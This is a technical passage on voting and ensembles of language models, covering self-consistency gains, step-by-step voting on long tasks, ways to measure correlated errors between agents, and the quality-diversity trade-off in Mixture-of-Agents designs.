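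Li and colleagues used a similar design in *More Agents Is All You Need* but didn't require worked examples or any special prompt. Both teams tested their methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Model | One answer | 40 votes | Gain in points | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama2-13B | 35% | 59% | 24 | Li and colleagues |
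| Llama2-70B | 54% | 74% | 20 | Li and colleagues |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 85% | 12 | Li and colleagues |

The gains are largest for models of middling accuracy, as the theory predicts. If a model is right 4% of the time, the right answer is seldom the one it gives most often, and a model that is right 73% of the time has less room to improve. Voting also raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 35.8% to 48.3% on a set of algebra questions with five options. The model was wrong on most of those questions, but its wrong answers must often have been split among the options.

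Some of the gain that Wang and colleagues reported may not come from voting. Their single answer came from greedy decoding, the equivalent of temperature 0, while their votes came from random sampling, so the figures measure the combined effect of switching to sampling and adding a vote. Li and colleagues compared 40 queries with one query, which is closer to the jury theorem's comparison.

The result that attracted the most attention was that Llama2-13B scored 59% with 40 votes, above the 54% that the much larger Llama2-70B scored with one answer. However, the smaller model needed more computation to do this. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so 40 answers from Llama2-13B take about seven times as much as one answer of similar length from Llama2-70B. Even the 15 answers with which the smaller model matched the larger one take nearly three times as much.

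Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. That is easy for a number or an option letter but not for a computer program, since two correct programs rarely match word for word. Li and colleagues instead chose the program whose text was most similar to the others. With 40 samples, this raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 67% to 73%. The method only approximates a vote, because programs that look alike can behave differently.

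### What it adds to reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. These models make fewer mistakes on a single try, so a vote has fewer to fix. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this effect with unusually good controls. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing anything else. Althoubi tested these and four other open models on five tests of mathematics and general or scientific knowledge, taking eight samples per question at the same temperature.

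On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, a majority vote over eight samples raised accuracy over a single sample by 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 points without it. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, because they started at 94.8% to 96.4% accuracy and the others at 84.4% to 90.2%. Voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors in both groups. On the other four tests, it removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without.

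Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, which makes it harder for the right answer to win the vote. When Qwen3-32B gave two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem, they matched 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on. But reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which wrong answers could outvote the right one. The share of questions with at most three right samples out of eight fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the five tests and the two Qwen3 models.

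On questions where only a minority of samples were right, the vote was still right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. This difference is consistent with concentrated errors making the vote less likely to be right, but there were few such questions, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that errors became more concentrated is much stronger, because the increase appeared in all ten comparisons.

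For a builder, the size of the remaining error matters more than whether the model reasons. If a model is right 95% of the time, removing a quarter of its errors gains a little over 1 point for eight times the calls. If it scores 60% on a harder task and voting removes 16% of the errors, the gain is about 6 points. The 6-point figure is only a rough guide, since Althoubi tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and the share of errors removed will vary with the task. The strongest models of late 2026 have almost nothing to gain on easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could gain at most 0.1 points on the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Repeated voting is more promising on tasks where even these models often fail but still give the right answer more often than any other.

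### Voting on each step of a long task

A small gain in accuracy matters much more when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a task has 100 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

If three independent agents vote on every step, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. That happens about 0.03% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 97% of the time. Using the same 300 calls to run the whole task three times and vote on the final results is far less effective, because errors are not removed before later steps build on them. At least two of the three runs are right only 30% of the time. Even if wrong runs never agree and three-way ties are settled at random, the vote is right only 45% of the time.

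Real tasks don't follow the 37% calculation exactly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a baseline, because an agent may notice a mistake and recover, or miss it and make further mistakes as a result. Recovery seems to be uncommon. In one set of 2,518 recorded runs that the paper discusses, agents seldom noticed their mistakes, and many runs never recovered from the first one.

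The definition of a step also matters. Critics of language models have applied the same calculation to single tokens, arguing that long outputs are bound to go wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. They synthesize other people's results and report no new experiment, but their argument is a good reason to count consequential decisions instead of tokens.

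*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system completed all of them without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning.

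Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. Most moves needed only the first three votes, though one needed 18 rounds.

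This rule uses the lead as evidence, like the calculation for the 8–6 vote. If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so a single answer per move has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step if the assumptions hold.

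The method depended partly on small steps. Votes count together only if the answers match exactly. If a model is right on 99% of moves and must produce 1,000 moves in one reply, it gets the whole sequence right about once in 23,000 tries, so the correct sequence would hardly ever receive a vote. With one move per call, nearly every vote goes to the right answer.

Majority voting also depended on errors being close to independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, they counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would be at most one or two in the whole puzzle. There were many more when they accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone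 wrong. The final system discarded any reply that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens and sampled again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it prevented some of the repeated errors on the same move.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well because every move had one right answer under a strategy the model was given. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably over a very long run. A step such as writing an email or choosing which customer to call has no single right answer, and someone must first divide the work into steps.

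Long tasks also make the question-by-question condition much stricter, because the right answer has to be the model's most likely answer on every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one on one step in 100,000, a million-step task contains about ten such steps, and extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong on each of them.

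## Measuring how often agents make the same mistakes

The jury theorem predicts the accuracy of a majority vote when voters err independently. Different language models often miss the same questions, so a builder has to measure how much their mistakes overlap before predicting how much voting will improve accuracy. The builder can calculate this overlap from each agent's answers to a set of questions with known correct answers.

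### Four numbers from one table

Measuring shared mistakes starts with a table of answers, with one row per question and one column per agent. A second table replaces each answer with 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Builders need both tables because the second doesn't show which wrong answer an agent gave.

Suppose two agents answer 100 questions. One is wrong on 20 of them, the other is wrong on 30, and both are wrong on 12. If they erred independently, both would be wrong on only about 6 (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). Error correlation puts the excess on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that the agents miss exactly the same questions:

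r = (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.30) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.33

Correlation between errors helps find agents that nearly duplicate each other, but it can reach 1 only if the two agents are equally accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the maximum correlation for any two error rates. The maximum is 0.28 for an agent that errs on 5% of questions and one that errs on 40%. A strong agent and a weak one can therefore show a low correlation even if the weak one misses every question that the strong one misses.

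Agreement on the same wrong answer is the share of questions missed by both agents on which their answers matched. If two agents missed 12 of the same questions and gave matching answers on 9 of them, it is 75%. When this share is high, wrong votes are likely to concentrate on one answer.

The effective number of votes converts k agents with average correlation r into a number of independent agents:

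k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By the earlier formula for the variance of a mean, averaging k agents with correlation r reduces variance as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent agents. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore equivalent to about 2.1 independent agents, and adding more agents with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/r, or 2.5.

The co-failure rate is the share of questions that every agent gets wrong. A vote or a router can only return an answer that some agent gave, so its accuracy can't exceed the oracle accuracy, which is one minus the co-failure rate. This limit doesn't apply to a model that writes its own final answer.

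The effective number of votes measures how much evidence the votes provide, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21 on 1,133 pairs of responses, which gives 3.5 effective votes per pair. Treating their votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations therefore exaggerates the evidence. In one category of questions, this mistake alone made the difference between two systems statistically significant in 28% of samples of 100 pairs.

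On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges, Hossain and colleagues compared several panels:

| Panel of judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
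| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes had the most accurate majority, because its members were so much better. (The ten small judges tied on 13% of the pairs, and the researchers counted ties as wrong, which lowers that panel's score.)

A builder who doesn't know the right answers can still catch some shared errors by asking agents about a claim and its opposite separately. If two agents both agree that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is more than 72, they have both accepted the same false claim, and the builder doesn't need to know which one is false. Gorbett and colleagues use these shared contradictions to set a minimum on the rate of shared errors. The minimum can be far below the true rate, because agents that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

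### Hard questions and shared misconceptions

Two agents may both answer a question wrong because it is hard or because they learned the same misconception. A plurality vote can often still produce the right answer to a hard question if the wrong answers differ, but a shared misconception leads agents to give the same wrong answer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, split shared wrong answers into these two parts. Among the questions that at least one of two agents misses, the share on which both give the same wrong answer equals

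(share on which both are wrong) × (share of those on which their answers match)

In the example, at least one agent is wrong on 38 questions. Both are wrong on 12 of these (32%), and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 12 (75%). Multiplying the two percentages gives 24%, the share of the 38 questions on which both agents make the same mistake. This split is useless when only two answers are possible, as in true-or-false questions or when a judge chooses between two responses, because two wrong agents must then agree.

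For numerical estimates, agents make the same mistake when they err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested for this with 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme values. Averaging all 15 models barely reduced the bias, which would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9 if the models' biases had been independent.

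### How much real models overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models chose the same wrong answers. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

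Even independent test-takers would pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because a well-written multiple-choice question often includes a wrong option that tempts people who half know the subject. The results therefore show that wrong votes concentrate, which is bad for a plurality vote, but they don't show the cause.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examined how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B.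 On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, though someone choosing a judge in advance might not have picked the best one.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Except for one rule that models dependence between judges, established combining rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels on any dataset. That rule did better on one dataset but worse than a plain vote on another.

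*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models. On 305 multiple-choice questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, about ten points above the average member but below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to these shared errors. Weak members probably contributed too, since four of the 15 models scored below 68%.

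At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and all 15 were wrong on the remaining five. One of those five concerned a document the models never received, and the researchers classed another as ambiguous and a third as contested legal doctrine. A faulty question looks like a failure of every agent, so it helps builders to read the questions behind a co-failure rate.

### How much of the overlap is question difficulty

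Kohli's figure of 94% depends on how independence is defined. The simulation sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and gave each judge its own error rates within each group. A judge that was right on 68% of the pairs with a given label in a group was given a 68% chance of being right on each one. In reality, nearly all the judges may find two-thirds of those pairs easy and the rest hard. The predicted accuracy is then too high, as it is when the jury theorem is given an average test score.

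Question difficulty therefore explains some of the 22-point gap, but how much is unclear. It accounted for 6.8% of the gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Using even finer groups can't show the exact share, because the pairs people disagree on aren't always the ones that are hard for models.

Kohli also estimated an effective number of votes for people by drawing ten of the 100 labels that annotators gave each sentence pair. Those ten labels amounted to only 5.8 effective votes on the main dataset and 4.0 on another. Labels drawn this way are independent once the pair is fixed, so the loss comes entirely from differences between the pairs. The models' figure of 2.2 is much lower, so how hard the pairs are for people doesn't explain all of the overlap in the models' mistakes.

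In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. After they accounted for item difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

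However, Jo and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulty from the same models' answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, almost no correlation remained, because the method treated a question that all the models missed as simply hard. The correlation returned when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently detailed account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

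Hossain and colleagues used a separate group of small open models to measure difficulty. Controlling for difficulty hardly changed the average correlation among the frontier judges, which went from 0.465 to 0.467 on RewardBench and from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second set. This is decent evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the correlation among frontier models, although small models may be poor guides to what frontier models find hard.

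A builder who only wants to predict a vote can ignore this dispute, because the vote will be wrong on any question that every agent misses, whatever the cause. The cause matters when deciding how to improve the panel. If a question is hard for every available model, swapping agents won't help, and the panel needs better models or more information. If the agents share a quirk that other models lack, adding one of those models might help.

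### Whether pairwise correlation sets the limit

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a minimum error for large panels from pairwise correlation. They consider true-or-false questions and give each model a hidden score on each question:

score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × (the model's own noise)

U is a normally distributed value that all the models share on that question, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which depends on its accuracy. In a very large panel the individual noise averages out, so the majority is wrong exactly when U is low enough to make most models err. If every model has accuracy a, this happens with probability

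Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.55, the panel's error can't fall below about 13%, however many models join. Within this model, no other combining rule can do better.

Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version with separate accuracies and correlations to 12 language models' answers on 8,366 true-or-false medical statements. The average hidden correlation was 0.55. Although the researchers fitted this version only to pairs of language models, it closely reproduced how often any given number of them were wrong at once.

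Pairwise figures don't always contain enough information for this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, with three or more agents, they can't determine the co-failure rate. Consider two panels of three agents, each answering 100 true-or-false questions:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 25 questions | none |
| Exactly two wrong | none | 75 questions (25 for each pair) |
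| Exactly one wrong | 75 questions (25 for each agent) | none |
| None wrong | none | 25 questions |
| Co-failure rate | 25% | 0% |
| Majority accuracy | 75% | 25% |

In both panels, each agent is wrong on 50 questions and each pair of agents is wrong together on 25, so the correlations between their errors are all zero and the effective number of votes is three. But Panel A's majority is right three times as often as Panel B's.

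Pairwise correlation is much more informative to a builder when it is close to 1, because voting can then correct almost no errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models predict stock movements. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their combined votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a majority of independent voters with the same individual accuracy.

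Chen explains large co-failure rates with a common-shock model. A share π of questions makes every agent fail, and on the others each agent errs independently with probability e. The co-failure rate of m agents is then

π + (1 − π)eᵐ

With π = 0.05 and e = 0.20, each agent is wrong 24% of the time and the correlation is only 0.17. The co-failure rate falls from 8.8% with two agents to 5.03% with five, but never below 5%. In the hidden-score model it would keep falling towards zero as the panel grows, because with enough agents the noise nearly always leads at least one of them to the right answer.

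The two models' error rates for majority voting also differ, but in the opposite direction. In this example, a majority vote among very many agents is wrong 5% of the time, whereas the formula from Turkmen and colleagues, fitted to the same pairwise figures, gives about 9.5%. The example's rate is lower because its shared errors are concentrated on a few hopeless questions, leaving fewer to affect the vote on the rest.

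Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a hidden-score model fitted to every pair predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. In random subsets of the models, the gap was zero with two models and grew as more were added. The gap is smaller with fewer models, which may be why the same kind of hidden-score model fitted the 12 medical models so well.

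This calculation requires the correlation of the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation of the ones and zeros in the error table. For the 67 models, the hidden-score correlation averaged 0.78 and the other averaged 0.53. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used 0.53 in place of 0.78, which made the observed co-failure rate look 32 times as high as predicted. The effective number of votes, however, uses the correlation of the ones and zeros.

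The evidence for common shocks comes from few events. The 95% interval for the 5.2% figure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and five faulty answer keys could account for almost a third of the 17 failures. An excess over the hidden-score model also appeared on two other open-ended tests, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

| Test | Questions all models missed | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
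|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics problems | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3% to 7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to 3%) |
| GPQA science, free answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%) |

The GPQA results show how much question format matters. Chen took 79 of the multiple-choice questions, each of which at least one model had answered correctly, and removed the options. According to a panel of five model judges, every model then got the same ten questions wrong. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

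Lucky guesses probably explain much of this difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. An oracle accuracy close to 100% on a multiple-choice test, including the 98.4% for Colombian law, is therefore weak evidence of what the models know. No combining rule can separate lucky guesses from knowledge using the answers alone. Builders should measure co-failure in the format their users will see.

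The best of the 67 models scored 83.6% on MATH-500. It missed 16.4% of the questions, including 5.2% that every model missed, so no vote or router could have gained more than 11.2 points over it. If even that gain wouldn't justify the panel's cost, there is no reason to build it.

Measuring co-failure takes more questions than measuring correlation. Kohli's effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 questions. But a builder who sees no co-failures in n questions can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions without a co-failure.

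### What predicts shared failure

Using models from different companies lowers error correlation less than one might expect:

| Source | Agents | Same company or family | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine judges | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen | 15 models on a mix of tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open models judging claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
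| Turkmen and colleagues | 12 models on medical statements | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The last row gives correlations of hidden scores, which run higher than the others. It also compares several closely related OpenAI models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so it may overstate how much a typical builder would gain by switching companies.

Even a real drop in correlation may prevent few joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, and two from different families did so 8.9% of the time. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families didn't help. Lowering the correlation has a limited effect because much of the overlap comes from the agents' individual error rates. For the two agents with 12 joint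 errors, cutting the correlation from 0.33 to 0.23 would still leave about 10.

A model's capability often predicts shared mistakes better than its company does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same with a regression. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on their wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added 5.0 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6). Jo and colleagues' reanalysis covered both teams' measures, so shared difficulty may account for part of these patterns.

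Choosing the best model from each company can therefore produce a panel whose members make many of the same mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes was 1.93, compared with 2.09 for the average group of seven. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In the Colombian-law test, too, the strongest models resembled each other more than they resembled weaker models from the same company.

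Researchers don't yet know which part of training leads strong models to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by training three small models with reinforcement learning on preference judgments. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this step alone doesn't explain the high correlation among frontier judges. However, the experiment was small, and frontier developers train their models far more extensively.

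Tieman and Markou searched 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts for traces of how the models generate text. They measured how well two models' replies compress together, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. Replies with similar phrasing and structure compress better together than apart. On each of the ten benchmarks, models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, after adjusting for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 with stronger measures of meaning.

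Panels of five models chosen for high diversity on this measure did modestly better than equally capable panels, giving 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions rather than 12.7. The measure needs no graded questions, so a builder can use it to screen candidate models before paying for an answer key.

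## Choosing the agents: samples of one model or different models

A builder can make agents' mistakes differ by resampling one model, raising its temperature, changing its prompt, giving each agent different information or tools, or using different models. This list runs roughly from the smallest effect on the errors to the largest. The bigger changes are also more likely to bring in a weaker agent, which can lower the ensemble's accuracy more than the difference in its mistakes raises it.

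### How much each option changes the errors

Resampling a model changes only the random choices it makes while generating text, so the samples still tend to fail on the same hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between samples of the best single model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for the effective number of votes, three samples of the best model are equivalent to 1.15 independent votes, and three different models are equivalent to 1.63.

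A higher temperature makes samples more varied but can lower their accuracy, so it makes sense to measure accuracy and error correlation at each temperature before choosing one.

Changing the prompt usually alters the answers less than switching models does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, gave eight models five prompts each. Replies from one model under different prompts were typically more alike than replies from different models under the same prompt. A single model may also fail to keep assigned roles distinct, such as "senior researcher" and "first-year student". *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) calls this a known limitation, and repeats its experiments with a different model for each agent to check that this limitation doesn't explain the results.

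Giving agents different information can correct mistakes that all the models share, such as the outdated savings limit in the housing benefit example, so for some questions it matters more than the choice of model. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that agents are less prone to copying one another's conclusions, known as herding, when each gets its own part of the evidence.

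The same survey notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a panel more than a stronger one that repeats the panel's errors. Suppose a forecaster's errors average zero and have a variance of 100. Averaging its forecasts with those of a second forecaster whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 with the first's reduces the variance to 95. If the second forecaster's errors instead have twice the variance but no correlation with the first's, averaging reduces it to 75.

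Using different models most reliably lowers the correlation between agents' errors, but names and descriptions are poor guides to which models differ. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models on science questions. DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.5 made very similar errors, which were unlike those of Qwen3, a model from the same company as Qwen3.5. Specialist training was also a poor guide. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tuned for physics and one for chemistry, did worse than the ordinary version in every field, especially physics and chemistry. They correctly answered some questions that the ordinary version missed, but those were spread across all the fields.

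### The quality-diversity trade-off

Suppose three agents vote on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The best agent is right with probability p, say 85%, and the two weaker agents are each right with a lower probability q. The vote differs from the best agent's answer only when both weaker agents disagree with it. On any given question, the probability that they correct its mistake is (1 − p)q², and the probability that they overturn its right answer is p(1 − q)².

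With q at 65%, the pair corrects a mistake on 6.3% of questions and overturns a right answer on 10.4%, so the panel scores 81%, below its best member. With q at 75%, the figures are 8.4% and 5.3%, and the panel scores 88%. Setting the two probabilities equal gives the break-even point:

q / (1 − q) = √(p / (1 − p))

For p = 85% this gives a q of about 70%. The requirement rises with the strength of the best agent. An agent at 95% needs partners above 81%, and one at 98% needs partners above 87.5%. (A rule that gives the best agent's answer more weight than the others can tolerate weaker partners.)

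Shared mistakes raise the break-even point slightly but greatly reduce the gain. Suppose all three agents fail on the same 10% of questions and err independently on the rest, with the same overall accuracies as before. The break-even point rises from 70% to 72%. With two partners at 75%, the panel now reaches 86.1% instead of 88.1%, barely above the best agent alone.

In practice, panels usually lose more than they gain from this trade-off when nobody has matched their members. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every set of three models from pools of 20 to 30 and counted a vote as right when at least two members were right.

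| Test | Models | Sets of three that beat their best member | Same, with the best member chosen on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 9.95% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 4.68% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue (chaining facts from documents) | 20 | 0.61% | 3.4% |

The last column gives a fairer comparison for the panels because it doesn't depend on picking the best model in hindsight. In every set, another member was right on some question the best member missed. However, the other two members overturned the best member's right answers 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

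### The dispute over Mixture-of-Agents

In a Mixture-of-Agents system, several models write replies and another model combines them into a final answer. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the design, reported that using several different models "consistently yielded better results" than taking the same number of replies from one model. Many builders took this as a reason to mix models.

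In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same six open models. They used the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares replies with GPT-4's own. The best of the six models won 53.1% of comparisons by itself, and the others won between 25.4% and 43.9%. Combining one reply from each model raised the win rate to 59.1%, but combining six replies from the best model, a design they call Self-MoA, raised it to 65.7%. The 2024 paper doesn't name the model it sampled, but they suspect it was a weaker one.

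They then tried three small models that were each best at a different task: general knowledge (MMLU), predicting what code does (CRUX) and mathematics (MATH). On each task, repeated samples of the best model for that task beat all 13 mixtures they tried. That comparison assumes the builder knows which kind of question is coming. When the questions came from all three tasks and the system couldn't identify the task, the best mixture scored 60.0% and repeated samples of the best all-round model scored 59.7%. A mixture can therefore help when the task is unknown, although the difference is tiny and the researchers picked the best of 13 mixtures after seeing the scores.

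Li, Lin and colleagues tried about 70 combinations of models and temperatures per task to separate the effect of quality from that of diversity. They measured quality as the agents' average accuracy and diversity as the effective number of distinct replies. Each helped when the other was held fixed. A typical difference in quality mattered 1.4 times as much as a typical difference in diversity on MMLU, 1.7 times as much on MATH and 3.2 times as much on CRUX. These ratios depend on which combinations they tried, and quality would matter less in a pool of more evenly matched models.

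Chen tested matched and unmatched panels with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The unmatched panels were all 455 sets of three from 15 models that ranged from cheap to frontier. On average, an unmatched panel's majority vote scored 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a set of easier tests.

The matched comparison used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. A mixed panel of three answers beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average. Chen repeated the calculation with 60 different splits of the samples, and the mixed panel won every time, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen considers the benefit supported on one kind of test but not established.

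These results are compatible because the gaps in quality between models were much larger in the AlpacaEval experiment than in Chen's matched group. In the AlpacaEval experiment, the best model was at least 9 points ahead of every other and almost 28 points ahead of the weakest, so replacing five of its six replies with those of other models greatly lowered the average quality. In Chen's group, even the weakest model scored above 72%, the break-even point that the formula gives when the best model scores 86.5%. The other models were good enough for their different mistakes to help, while repeated samples of one model made mostly the same mistakes.

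Mixing two similarly accurate models doesn't always beat sampling one of them, though. With single answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4% on MMLU and Qwen2-7B scored 66.2%. When Li, Lin and colleagues had Qwen combine six replies, it scored 71.3% with six from Llama, 70.7% with three from each, and 69.0% with six from Qwen. Mixing was still a reasonable choice, because the single-answer scores gave little reason to prefer Llama. In another test, they combined 30 replies from Qwen, then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by around 2 points, and adding a model about 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

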